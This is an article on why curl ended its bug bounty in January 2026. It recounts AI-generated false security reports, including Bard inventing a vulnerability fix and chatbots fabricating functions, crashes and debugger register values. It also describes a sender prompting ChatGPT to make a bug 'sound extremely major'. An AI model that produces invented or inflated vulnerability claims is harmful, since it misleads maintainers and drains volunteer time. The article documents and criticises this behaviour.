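# Why curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, and what followed

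## How curl receives vulnerability reports and how its bounty worked

curl is a free, open-source program that transfers data over the internet. From April 2019 to 31 January 2026 the people who maintain it offered money to anyone who reported a security flaw in it, a standing offer of the kind that software makers call a bug bounty. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced the end of the offer on his blog, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He hoped to stop a stream of worthless reports, many of them the work of AI.

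### The software and its maintainers

Typing "curl" and a web address into a terminal returns the contents of that page. Most people use curl without knowing it, through libcurl, a library that other developers build into their own products. According to Stenberg's slides *the state of curl* (2026), the code handles 27 transfer protocols, has run on 111 operating systems, including Android, iOS and those of several games consoles, and has thirty billion installations. Nobody can verify the installation figure, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of 8 May 2026 that his graph of installations came from his own estimates and guesses.

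curl is a small project with no legal entity of its own. It keeps its donations with Open Collective, a service that holds money for informal groups. They came to about $133,500 in May 2026. Stenberg is the only person who works on curl full time, and his employer, wolfSSL, sells commercial support for it. More than 1,500 people have contributed changes, but a handful of maintainers review those changes, fix bugs and make the releases.

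Security reports go to an even smaller group, the curl security team. It had seven members for much of the bounty's life, and *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) lists six as of October 2026. Members join by invitation, are not paid for the role, and also make the project's main decisions. In a July 2025 post on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that he could lose three hours to a bad report and still have time for other work, but that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

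Their work matters because a vulnerability, meaning a fault that an attacker could use to harm users, spreads with every copy of the code. Stenberg described a bad one in *how i made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). He introduced it in February 2020, when he rewrote the part of curl that connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, an intermediary server that forwards traffic. SOCKS5 allows host names of up to 255 bytes. If a name was longer, curl was supposed to look up the address itself, but when the proxy answered slowly, a variable went back to its earlier value and curl tried to pass the name to the proxy. It then copied the name into a block of memory that could be too small, and the excess overwrote adjacent memory. An attacker who ran a website could trigger this by redirecting a visiting program to an address with a host name more than 16,000 characters long.

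The flaw was in curl for 1,315 days before Jay Satiro reported it. By then, Stenberg estimated that curl had over twenty billion installations. An installation was open to attack only if the program using curl connected through a SOCKS5 proxy in a particular mode and followed redirects automatically. Some years before the bounty closed, Stenberg wrote that he knew of no curl vulnerability that had ever seriously harmed a curl user. The team worries about the harm one very bad flaw could do across so many installations.

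### From private report to public advisory

On 8 November 2024, a researcher named Harry Sintonen reported a much smaller problem, and the way it was handled shows how the procedure worked while the bounty ran. curl can read logins and passwords for websites from a file called .netrc. It can also follow redirects, in which one site sends the visitor on to another. When curl did both, it could send the first site's password to the second if the file listed the second site without a password, according to curl's *netrc and redirect credential leak* (2024).

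He submitted this through HackerOne, a commercial platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies and projects. Only the reporter and the security team could see a report at that stage. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the next steps. The team answered within an hour on average, then began triage, which meant deciding whether the report described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. Triage took from hours to several days. Members read the code and the protocol's documentation, questioned the reporter and ran the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the fault. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours.

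If the team accepted the report, it settled a severity with the reporter. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy has four grades:

- LOW: the flaw is truly hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it depends on rare options or exact timing.
- MEDIUM: it is easier to exploit, but something else usually has to go wrong before it becomes serious.
- HIGH: it is a serious problem in itself, and exploiting it is not hard.
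- CRITICAL: a remote stranger can easily take over a system through it, in a common configuration and without any action by the user.

The team grades the severity of flaws itself and refuses to use CVSS, the numerical scoring scheme common elsewhere in the industry, because it thinks the scores often miss what matters about a flaw. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that reporters normally rate their findings several degrees worse than the team does, and the team sometimes imposes a grade over the reporter's objections. It graded Sintonen's password leak LOW, which fits a flaw that needed both a redirect and an oddly incomplete password file.

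Once the maintainers had a fix for a LOW or MEDIUM flaw, they added it to the public code straight away without mentioning its security purpose, so that it got ordinary testing before the next release. They held back fixes for HIGH and CRITICAL flaws until about 48 hours before a release, to give attackers less time to study the change. curl normally publishes a new version every eight weeks.

Meanwhile the team wrote an advisory, a public notice that explained the mistake, its possible consequences and the versions it affected, and credited the finder. It also assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security tools and databases use for a particular vulnerability. curl has authority to issue its own CVEs. About a week before the release, the team warned the makers of open-source operating systems so they could prepare updates. In Sintonen's case, Stenberg (2024) dates this warning to 3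 December in the advisory's timeline. The team released the fixed version and the advisory on 11 December, 33 days after the report. It then opened the HackerOne report to the public, as it did with all reports, valid or not, and the finder could claim the money. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2024-11053*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists Sintonen's award as $505.

The team has since changed parts of this procedure. It left HackerOne when the bounty closed and returned on 1 March 2026 without rewards. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026) announced this change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

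### Vulnerability, bug or "not applicable"

Most reports never lead to a CVE. Some describe a fault that is real but harmless to security. For example, curl can fall into a busy-loop, repeating the same step and using all of a processor's capacity until a time limit stops it. In its policy, the team calls a long busy-loop "a nasty bug" but does not treat it as a vulnerability, because applications must already cope with legitimate transfers that load the processor just as heavily. The maintainers fix such faults and discuss them in the open. They call each one "just a bug", which Stenberg (2026) defined in *Scrutinize our assessments* as anything with no security effect, or one too slight to rate even LOW.

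Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes judgement. The curl project treats a small memory leak, where a program gradually holds on to more memory than it needs, as just a bug. A large leak may count as a vulnerability, because an attacker could use it to exhaust a machine's memory. A reporter can therefore find a real flaw but misjudge its danger, and the team has to work through the details to assess the risk.

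Other reports contain neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Within a month of the launch in 2019, several people had reported that anybody could edit the project's wiki, which was intentional. The team closes reports like this as "not applicable". According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a researcher loses five reputation points for a report closed this way and gains seven when a project resolves a vulnerability they reported. A report closed as "informative", meaning that its information is valid but calls for no action, does not change the score. Stenberg considered the penalty a mild deterrent, but it also gave some reporters a motive to dispute the label, which meant more correspondence for the team.

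### Where the money came from

Shortly before its 2019 bounty, curl had run another that collapsed within a few months. The project had also tried relying on other organisations' schemes, with unpredictable results for researchers. On 22 April 2019, Stenberg (2019) announced a new programme on the project's mailing list in *the curl hackerone bug bounty*. HackerOne would host it, and curl would pay up to $2,000 per vulnerability. The offer covered any confirmed, previously unreported vulnerability in the latest release. Code still under development did not qualify, because the maintainers wanted room to make mistakes there.

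In the launch post on daniel.haxx.se, he argued that curl was competing for skilled researchers' limited time with other projects and companies that paid for it, and that researchers who might earn money were less likely to give up before finding anything. He conceded that it was odd to reward people who find faults but not those who write or repair the code. However, curl could not afford to pay everybody, and he thought donors would more readily fund a bounty than general wages.

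Donations paid for the early rewards, and the team kept them small at first because it did not know how many claims would come. The first two rewards, in May 2019, went to Wenchao Li ($150) and to a researcher using the name l00p3r ($200), both for flaws rated LOW. The programme paid $1,400 in its first year. Donations were coming in much faster than the team was spending them, so it kept raising the amounts. The largest award had reached $700 by the summer of 2020, when someone pointed out to Stenberg that Apple had just paid a researcher $100,000 for a single flaw. By September 2021 curl had paid almost $17,000 in total.

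The funding changed that month, when HackerOne (2021) relaunched the Internet Bug Bounty (IBB), a scheme dating from 2013, as a pooled fund to which its corporate customers could give between 1 and 10 per cent of their own bounty spending. Facebook, GitHub, Shopify and TikTok were among the first partners, and curl was among the projects covered. Stenberg was sceptical at first because he remembered the old IBB paying small sums for two or three curl flaws and achieving nothing else. He wrote in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021) that he was persuaded because the fund would raise its own money and curl's security team alone would still decide what counted as a vulnerability. The IBB's only role was to pay the bounty after the team had made its decision.

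The fund gave 80 per cent of each reward to the finder and 20 per cent to the project. In the published versions of the fund's rules, HackerOne (2026) justified the project's share as support for the overworked volunteers who repair the flaws. For the SOCKS5 overflow, Satiro received $4,660 and curl $1,165. The fund paid only after a project had fixed and published a vulnerability, so curl now received money for every confirmed flaw but none for the hours spent rejecting false reports.

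Awards for the more serious flaws rose well above the original maximums. Stenberg gave the typical amounts in *curl bug-bounty stats*, his October 2024 review of the programme.

| Severity | Ceiling in April 2019 | Typical award by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | $500 | about $500 |
| MEDIUM | $1,000 | about $2,500 |
| HIGH | $1,500 | almost $5,000 |
| CRITICAL | $2,000 | no such flaw confirmed |

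### Who earned it, and Stenberg's verdict in 2024

By the time of that review the programme had made 69 payouts, worth $84,260, to 27 people. Sintonen received 25 of them, worth $29,620. Hiroki Kurosawa came next with eight ($9,800), followed by Axel Chong and Patrick Monnerat with four each and a researcher called z2_ with three. These five collected about 69 per cent of the money. Anyone in the world could take part, but much of the money went to a few people who knew curl well and reported repeatedly. Stenberg wrote that the best of them understood the protocols, curl's architecture and its source code, and looked for places where these did not match.

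He called the programme "an absolute and undisputed success" and a key part of keeping users safe. It had brought in roughly one confirmed vulnerability a month, nearly all rated LOW or MEDIUM. He took the shift towards milder flaws as a sign that more people were searching harder and that the project was introducing fewer serious mistakes. The team typically sent a first response in under an hour and had never missed its 24-hour target for doing so. It typically needed 36 hours to confirm that a reported problem was a real vulnerability.

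The figures cannot show how many of those flaws researchers would have reported without being paid. They would certainly have reported some, since a team from the Chinese company Tencent reported two vulnerabilities that curl fixed in February 2019, before there was a bounty. Stenberg's case is still reasonable, because so much of the work came from people who reported flaws repeatedly and, with a few exceptions, accepted payment.

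About two-thirds of all reports up to then had been not applicable. This did not trouble him much, because the team could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes. He saw a danger in bad reports that looked good. A long, well-argued text from a person or an AI could take a long time to disprove, and enough of them could stop the project's other work.

The maintainers use the term "AI slop" for reports that someone has generated with AI and whose claims are false or invented. Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, a set of slides for a talk, examined one that blamed a function that did not exist in curl. The crash it described never happened, and the debugger session offered as proof was made up, including the contents of the processor's registers. Stenberg also keeps a public list of examples sent to the bounty, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. A report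 that AI helped to find or write is not slop if its claims are accurate. People have always sent in nonsense without AI too, and the same slides include a person's warning that curl's source code repository had been discovered, although it has always been public.

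## The first AI-generated reports, 2023 and 2024

In the bounty's first years, people wrote false reports without AI, and these rarely took long to reject. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post of 2 January 2024, Stenberg called the senders "luck seekers". They searched curl's source code for suspicious patterns, or at best ran a security scanner over it, and submitted the results unchecked, hoping for a small reward. He compared their reports to the most stupid kind of email spam. Such reports had never been a big problem, he wrote, even though only 64 of the 415 reports received by then had described real vulnerabilities.

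One such report from March 2022, *Use of Unsafe function || Strcpy* (shobhit2401200, 2022), listed places where the code called strcpy, a C function that copies text in memory without checking whether it will fit. Careless use of strcpy can cause a buffer overflow like the SOCKS5 flaw, in which data too long for its block of memory overwrites whatever lies next to it. The sender rated the problem HIGH, but the file paths in the report clearly showed that all the calls were in test programs that curl's developers use to check their work. The team closed the report as not applicable.

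OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and bounty hunters soon began using it. In January 2023 Immunefi, a platform that runs bounties for cryptocurrency projects, banned 15 people for submitting reports written with ChatGPT, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto White Hat Platform Immunefi Banned 15 ChatGPT-Generated Bug Reports. Here's Why* (2023). The first curl case Stenberg discussed in his post came nine months later.

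### The leak that Bard made up

It arrived while the team was dealing with a serious vulnerability. On 30 September 2023 the team had received Satiro's report of the SOCKS5 overflow. Stenberg could quickly tell that this was not an ordinary "gold digger" report, as he put it in a weekly email to his readers, *[Daniel's week] October 6, 2023* (Stenberg, 2023). The team considered grading the flaw CRITICAL before settling on HIGH. It then announced that a fix would come out on 11 October, under the identifier CVE-2023-38545, and shared the details only with the makers of open-source operating systems. Large companies wrote to ask for an early look, but Stenberg refused unless they had a support contract and a good reason.

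The day before publication, a HackerOne user reported that details of the vulnerability were already public. shelldoit (2023), in *[Critical] Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet* had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the vulnerability. Bard's answer included a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, the programmer's name and the identifier of the change. The user claimed to have easily built a working attack from this, and demanded that the curl team remove the information from the internet immediately.

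Bard's answer was made up. It described an integer overflow, in which a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold, in the function programs use to set curl's options. The real flaw was in the code that connects to SOCKS5 proxies. Part of the supposed fix checked whether a number was larger than its type allows, which can never be true. Stenberg recognised fragments of older curl vulnerabilities, mixed with invented figures and identifiers. Made-up details that an AI system presents as fact are known as hallucinations. The team could close the report quickly because the sender had named Bard as the source. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 20, 2023* (Stenberg, 2023) that the report was so bad that nobody wasted much time on it.

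By coincidence, the fix did leak that evening. About ten hours before the planned release, a vendor that had received the details in confidence put the patch in a public code repository, according to *[Daniel's week] October 13, 2023* (Stenberg, 2023). The team kept to its timetable because a rushed release might have contained mistakes. Migacz (2023) took the blame two days later in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo*, a message sent from a Red Hat address. So for a few hours the title of shelldoit's report was true, although everything under it was still wrong. The team could hardly have ignored a message with that title, because a genuine warning would have looked much the same.

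### The WebSocket report of 28 December 2023

The other case in Stenberg's post took more work. It concerned WebSocket, a protocol that lets a client and a web server exchange messages over a connection that stays open. curl's support for WebSocket was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it, which helped Stenberg stay relaxed when he opened the report. He had not come across the sender, but the account had a decent reputation score on HackerOne.

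*Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024) linked to the exact line of code at fault, listed steps to reproduce the problem and proposed a replacement for the line. It was written in good English and warned that an attacker might be able to run any code they liked on the victim's machine. Its severity score was 8.6 (Hackaday's *This Week in Security*, 2024). Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report.

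As in 2022, the suspect function was strcpy. A client that opens a WebSocket connection sends the server a random value called a nonce, and curl copied its text form into a block of 40 bytes. The attack required a nonce too long for the block, but curl generates the nonce itself from 16 random bytes, which come to about 25 characters as text, so an attacker cannot lengthen it. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, worked this out when the report became public. The code also checked the length before copying. The sender's instructions ended with a suggestion to observe that strcpy was running without proper checks, and included nothing that would make curl crash.

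Another commenter had some sympathy for the suspicion. Somebody reading only that part of the file could not be sure that the length curl checked was the text's true length, because this depended on a function defined elsewhere. An automated code checker might reasonably have flagged it. That would have justified asking the developers a question, but hardly reporting a serious vulnerability.

Stenberg sent his standard acknowledgement. Nineteen minutes later, he had read the code three times without finding an overflow, so he asked where it was and how it would happen. One reply began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", referring to Stenberg in the third person. According to a Hacker News commenter, the sender also presented lines that were not in curl as the code in question. The commenter guessed that the sender had fed the source to a chatbot in pieces,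 and that the chatbot no longer had the original passage by the time Stenberg asked his questions. The sender answered further questions with more invented details. Stenberg closed the report as not applicable the same afternoon.

He saw several signs that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Bard, had written the replies, but he could not be certain. A reader of his post pointed out another sign: when asked why they kept addressing a different user, the sender replied in barely coherent English, which the reader took to be the only answer written without help.

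### "Better crap is worse"

The mistake in the WebSocket report was much like the one in the 2022 strcpy report. Both senders found a function with a bad reputation and assumed that using it made the code unsafe. Stenberg considered the WebSocket report worse because it was much better presented.

Stenberg argued that a person has to look at every security report, since any of them might be real. Security takes priority over almost everything else in the project, so a developer will put aside an annoying bug or a new feature to investigate. If the report is false, that other work is delayed and curl is no safer. A crude report wastes a few minutes, but a convincing one keeps the developer looking for a fault that does not exist, and they may doubt their own reading of the code before they doubt the sender's. Stenberg added that dealing with rubbish drains people's energy as well as their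 time.

Clear prose and an attached patch had also been useful clues, because they suggested that somebody had spent hours on the problem. Hackaday said LLMs added an "illusion of competence", which a maintainer has to get past before finding that the claim is bogus. Sending such a report takes almost no effort, and Stenberg again compared it to email spam, where the burden falls on the people who receive it.

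The two cases were weak evidence of a crisis. The Bard report took the team very little effort, and the WebSocket report took up part of one day. Stenberg worried about what would happen as such reports became common, and he saw little to discourage them beyond HackerOne's mild reputation penalty. He complained that the platform gave him no way to ban a sender, then added a correction when he learned that it did and he had been looking in the wrong place. Some readers suggested charging a dollar per report. Others replied that this would shut out people who could not pay, including employees whose companies would not pay for them.

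Hackaday thought the long-term answer might be to detect LLM-written reports and mark them as spam. Stenberg was more cautious, because many reporters are not fluent in English and he found nothing wrong with using AI to translate a report or improve its wording. Signs of AI in a report therefore did not prove that its claims were false, which was one reason bad reports took so long to dismiss. He suspected that maintainers would learn to reject reports with those signs anyway, and regretted that this would include reports from people who had used AI only for help with the language.

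Stenberg had yet to find a good example of AI discovering a security problem in curl, but he was convinced that tools would come along that could, at least part of the time. He thought they would work far better if an intelligent person checked the output, even briefly. He also expected more LLM-generated rubbish in the meantime. Both forecasts proved right, and in 2026 he wrote that false AI reports had practically disappeared since that spring, while accurate ones were arriving in large numbers.

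### December 2024

Stenberg's list of false AI reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) includes several from the last months of 2024. Two of these, *Buffer overflow in strcpy* (rootgh0st, 2024) and *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution* (tix01, 2024), are nearly the same. Both reporters rated their finding CRITICAL and described a "classic" overflow triggered by the unsafe use of strcpy. They placed the vulnerability in "the program", wording that could apply to any program. The reports became public less than four weeks apart under different user names. Two people may have asked a chatbot the same question, or one may have copied the other.

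The report that brought press attention, number 2887487, arrived on Sunday 8 December. In *Buffer Overflow Risk in Curl_inet_ntop and inet_ntop4*, napol-webug (2024) began by professing love for curl and apologising in case the report was wrong. A long analysis followed, with headings, sample programs, a proposed fix and five kinds of damage an attack might do. napol-webug argued that, in the code that converts an internet address from binary to text, strcpy could copy the text into a block of memory too small for it.

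The sample program in the report disproves this. It tries to copy the address 192.168.0.1, which is 11 characters long, into a 10-byte block. But just before calling strcpy, the program compares the length of the text with the size of the block and returns an error if the text is too long. Anyone who ran it would have seen a message that the function had failed, and no overflow. The sender predicted a crash and stated that a memory-checking tool "will detect" the fault, which suggests that nobody had run the program. The proposed fix contained the same length check as the code it was meant to repair.

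Stenberg and another curl developer first tried to help, but a follow-up question brought another long block of text, according to It's FOSS's *Curl is Done With AI Slop*. The answers soon became inconsistent, according to heise online's *To the point of burnout*. Stenberg then told the sender that this was obvious AI slop. Gizmodo's *Bogus AI-Generated Bug Reports Are Driving Open Source Developers Nuts* quoted his objection to the sender "not telling us that an AI did this for you" and then continuing the discussion with more of the same. He closed the report, and the sender complained about the treatment.

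Within days, The Register, Slashdot and several other sites had covered the exchange. Stenberg changed the bounty programme's text to require reporters to disclose any use of AI and to strongly advise them against using it. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2024* (Stenberg, 2024) that he was "pretty sure" the new rule would have no effect, but that it gave the team something to link to in its replies.

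On Friday of the same week, someone posted at least twelve AI-written bug reports on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Each targeted a widely used project, including curl. In some, the sender had accidentally pasted in their conversation with ChatGPT. The sender had asked it to find the major bug in a piece of code, received a plausible but false answer, and told it to write this up and make it "sound extremely major". GitHub removed the account and its posts within four hours. curl took bounty claims through HackerOne, so the sender could not have claimed a bounty with the public GitHub report.

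Other maintainers were complaining of the same thing by then. Five days before the report that drew the press, Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, published *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024). He listed LLMs, faulty scanner results and a lack of critical thinking as possible causes. Larson handled reports for several Python projects, including pip, which installs Python packages, and urllib3, a library that makes web requests. In one case that the security company Socket quoted from the post, a tool had flagged urllib3 for using SSLv2, an obsolete form of encryption, when the code mentioned SSLv2 only to disable it.

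Larson had seen only a few AI-written reports himself, though the number was growing. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes his argument that the problem was hard to tackle because it was spread across so many projects. He feared that volunteers would burn out, and advised maintainers to treat such reports as if they were malicious, even if the sender had only wanted to save effort. He also suggested publishing offenders' names and limiting how many reports a person could send. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg heard similar complaints from many other projects once he began to speak loudly about slop.

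These accounts show that curl was not the only project affected, but they are mostly the impressions of a few maintainers, and none includes a measurement of how common the false reports were. In January 2025, Larson said in IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025) that he did not think there were many workable technical ways to stop such reports on a large scale.

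## The surge of 2025 and the measures tried before closing the bounty

The disclosure rule of December 2024 did not stop false AI reports. Five more had reached curl by the first weekend of May 2025, when Stenberg and other developers were in Prague for curl up, the project's conference. A sixth arrived that weekend and made him decide that enough was enough, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025).

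### The HTTP/3 report of 4 May

On LinkedIn, Stenberg singled out the report that had exhausted his patience. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) was laid out like a professional security tester's work, with numbered chapters, programs to run, a guide to analysing the crash and advice on defence. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages, and it can carry many exchanges, called streams, over one connection. In the supposed attack, a malicious server would send curl data that made streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. curl would follow the loop, corrupt its own memory and crash, and might even run the attacker's code.

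To test this, a maintainer had to download aioquic, a Python library that can act as an HTTP/3 server, apply the sender's patch to it, start the server and connect to it with curl. The server would send long runs of the letter A and then trigger the loop. According to the report, GDB, a tool for examining a running program, would then show traces like those left by real attacks: a crash in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, and the value 0x4141414141414141 in one of the processor's registers. Computers store a capital A as the hexadecimal number 41, so this value would have meant that the server's data had ended up where it could take control of the program.

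Stenberg replied, "There is no function named like this", according to The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025). The name was believable because it begins with ngtcp2, a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. A program cannot crash in a function that does not exist, so the debugger session and the register contents were also made up.

The patch did not work either. Purdy reported in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, an Ars Technica article from the same week, that it did not fit the latest versions of the Python tool. The curl developers pointed this out and asked for a new patch but never got one. Instead, the sender gave basic instructions for applying a patch and answered questions that nobody had asked, such as "What is a Cyclic Dependency?"

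Other details suggest that nobody checked the text before sending it. The patch labels the old and new versions of the file 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders. A comment in the server program gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opens 50. The report calls the crash "expected output", and the line for the author's name on its last page is blank.

The team closed the report as not applicable and made it public as an example. In February 2026, Stenberg said at the open-source conference FOSDEM that he had been a little inexperienced at the time and had wasted far too long on the report. According to The New Stack, the software engineer Randy Clinton noticed that the reporter seemed to have earned more than $1,900 from other bounties on HackerOne, including those of Adobe and Starbucks.

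Jim Clover, who runs an IT company, gave the report to ChatGPT, which correctly answered that the report cited functions that did not exist. He suggested that curl screen its reports this way. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation had already argued against the idea in March, saying it would increase the use of generative AI and encourage investors to pay for more. Clover's test was also easy, since he already knew that the report was false. A filter would have to reject false reports without rejecting the rare real one.

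### The rules of May 2025

Stenberg announced two new rules on LinkedIn and Mastodon, and Willison (2025) reproduced the text on his blog on 6 May. Anyone reporting a curl vulnerability on HackerOne now had to answer the question "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Those who said yes could expect a series of follow-up questions to check that a thinking person was involved. The team would also immediately ban anyone who submitted what it considered AI slop.

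Stenberg wrote that the project was "effectively being DDoSed". In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a service so many requests that it can no longer serve its real users. The reports took up the curl team's time in a similar way, although the reporters were not coordinating and most of them probably meant no harm. In his email of 9 May, he added that the issue was the imbalance between the effort of submitting a report and that of dismissing it, rather than AI itself.

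He also wrote that curl had still not seen a single valid security report made with AI help. He could only know this about reports where the use of AI was obvious or admitted, so he might have missed valid reports from researchers who used it well. Accurate AI-assisted findings began to reach curl that autumn.

Commenters on LinkedIn immediately doubted that the question would help. Damian Mulligan, a developer, expected people who abused the system to carry on whether or not there was a box to tick. Hasnain Lakhani, an engineer at the software company Databricks, wondered what projects would do when people lied. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the question had worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

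The team carried out its threat of bans. Four reports arrived in the week after the announcement, and *[Daniel's week] May 16, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) records that Stenberg banned the sender of the only one he considered AI slop. The other three were not vulnerabilities either, although two led the team to fix related bugs. A banned user could open another account the next day.

The same week, he wrote a longer policy for everyone who contributed to curl. He asked for comments on a draft in *AI guidelines* (Stenberg, 2025), a message to the project's mailing list on 12 May, and published the finished version three days later. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025) summarised its three parts. People reporting security problems had to disclose any use of AI and make sure their claims were accurate. Code changes would be judged on their quality, whatever tools the contributors had used. Translators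 could use AI too, but the project wanted them to disclose it.

Under the advice on security reports, reporters were to confirm that the problem existed and behaved as the AI had described, then write the report themselves and explain the problem as they understood it. Anyone who checked the HTTP/3 report this way would have had to look for the missing function. Stenberg did not forbid AI, because he thought that curl could not enforce a ban and would not benefit from one. The bounty's own terms were less welcoming to AI, and in July still included the advice "You are normally much better off avoiding AI", as quoted in Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025).

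Careful reporters could follow the guidelines, and Stenberg was happy for other projects to copy them. The guidelines were less effective against people who submitted a chatbot's answer without reading it, since those people were unlikely to read the rules.

### Recognising slop and publishing it

Much of the team's defence still depended on recognising bad reports early. Stenberg told Ars Technica that such reports were easy to spot because they were so friendly and polite, with perfect English and neat bullet points. One sender had accidentally left in the instruction to the chatbot, which ended "and make it sound alarming".

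Stenberg gave a fuller list of signs in his slides for the FOSDEM talk. False AI reports were far too long from the initial submission, had capital letters throughout their titles, and used many dashes and emoji. When the team asked a question, the reply was long and full of apologies, and often strayed from the question. He called the person submitting the report a "copy-and-paste proxy" between the maintainers and a chatbot. He told the audience that people who found bugs tended to be a little annoyed, and that no human had ever begun a report by apologising for having found one. In the past, the team had often had to ask reporters for more information.

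These signs helped with the crudest cases, but the way a report was written didn't show whether its claim was true, so the team still had to check the code. In May, Stenberg already suspected that he had missed some slop reports in his count.

When he was sure enough, he added the report to his public list, kept under the username bagder. The list links only to reports sent to the bounty programme as vulnerabilities. It had 21 entries by 14 July and 36 by 23 November. In five of the titles, reporters complain about strcpy, the copying function involved in several false alarms from 2022 to 2024. In the second half of 2025, a reporter again alleged a buffer overflow at the start of a WebSocket connection.

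It was not always clear which reports belonged on the list of AI slop. In *[Daniel's week] July 11, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), he picked out the strangest report of the week, which warned that curl could read any file through an address beginning with file://. Such an address names a file on the user's own computer, so curl was doing what the user had asked. He did not mark this report as AI slop, but another that made much the same complaint later that summer went on the list. The two claims were equally wrong and wasted time in the same way, so the label depended on his guess about whether someone had used AI to write the report.

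The list was also meant to shame people. Stenberg argued, in remarks It's FOSS (2026) quoted the following January, that exposing and ridiculing those who wasted the team's time was one of the better ways to teach people not to report a bug unless they understood it and could reproduce it. He told the FOSDEM audience that shaming had worked to some degree, though not enough to end the reports. Ridicule was also hard to reconcile with his belief that many of the senders honestly thought they were helping. It could only deter people who knew about the list, and a newcomer with a chatbot probably did not.

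### What curl asked of HackerOne

Stenberg could change the wording of curl's form and ban individual accounts, but HackerOne controlled the platform. He had raised the problem with the company before, and in May he again asked it to do "something stronger". He wanted better tools to stop this behaviour and was willing to help develop them. On 9 May he said that HackerOne was taking the matter seriously and had told him it was working on improvements.

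HackerOne publicly defended the use of AI. Alex Rice, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told The New Stack that reports with hallucinated vulnerabilities counted as spam under the company's code of conduct and would lead to enforcement, but that HackerOne judged reports by their results, not by how they were written. He said report quality was rising overall, partly because AI helped people whose first language was not English, and that the company had not found widespread evidence of hallucinated reports. This does not contradict Stenberg's account, because quality could rise across HackerOne's customers as a whole while curl received much worse reports.

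Tobias Heldt, co-founder of the security company XOR, proposed that researchers pay a small deposit with each report and get it back if the report met a basic standard. Stenberg said this could work and that companies like HackerOne should perhaps take the lead. By July he was less keen. Charging people to report a vulnerability seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be as open as possible, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money.

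In his July post on slop, Stenberg wrote that it was not "super obvious" to him how HackerOne should change. He asked for more settings that the team could adjust, and made them a condition of keeping the programme there. In January 2026, he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that HackerOne's reputation system and the settings available to curl had not been enough.

Stenberg was more sympathetic to the platforms in an early 2026 interview, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* (Holterhoff). He thought they were in the best position to act, but said they were struggling to find the right controls because every project wanted to allow different things. Private security reports were especially hard to manage because only a few trusted people can see an unpublished vulnerability, whereas anyone can help sort through public bug reports.

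### "Death by a thousand slops"

The May rules may have seemed to work for a few weeks. In his weekly email of 27 June, Stenberg (2025) wrote that there appeared to be slightly fewer AI slop reports, and wondered whether the drop was temporary.

In the week ending 11 July, the team received six security reports and closed all six as not applicable, though it marked only one as AI slop. In one of the six, the reporter insisted that curl was insecure because it still allowed TLS 1.0, an old version of the encryption used for web traffic. Stenberg disagreed, but the report led him to think that curl should perhaps refuse such old versions by default, and he started work on the change.

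On 14 July he published the post, *Death by a thousand slops*. He counted eight reports in the previous week, compared with an average of about two a week that year. The eight evidently included reports of every kind, since so few of the reports in his email three days earlier had been AI slop. He also complained of "human slop", bad reports that the team often suspected came from an AI but could not immediately trace to one. By then about a fifth of the year's submissions were AI slop, and about a twentieth were genuine vulnerabilities.

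Each report took several people's time because Stenberg encouraged his colleagues to weigh in, to help the team judge it correctly. He also wrote of the "emotional toll" of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities", and wanted a change to protect the team's sanity. In his slides the following February, he listed sleep and mental health among the things that suffered.

The post also contained his first public suggestion that curl might stop paying. In May, when a security tester told him to drop the bounty and hire full-time staff, he had replied that curl had paid $86,000 for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities and that no professional would come close to that. In July he wrote that without a reward, people would have less reason to ask a chatbot random questions in the hope of income. Curl would also become less attractive to some highly skilled researchers, but he thought it might have to accept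 that loss.

He was not sure that it would work. Many of the senders seemed to believe AI companies' claims about their products, and might keep reporting because they wanted to help. He therefore decided to keep the bounty running as before while the team spent the rest of 2025 evaluating it.

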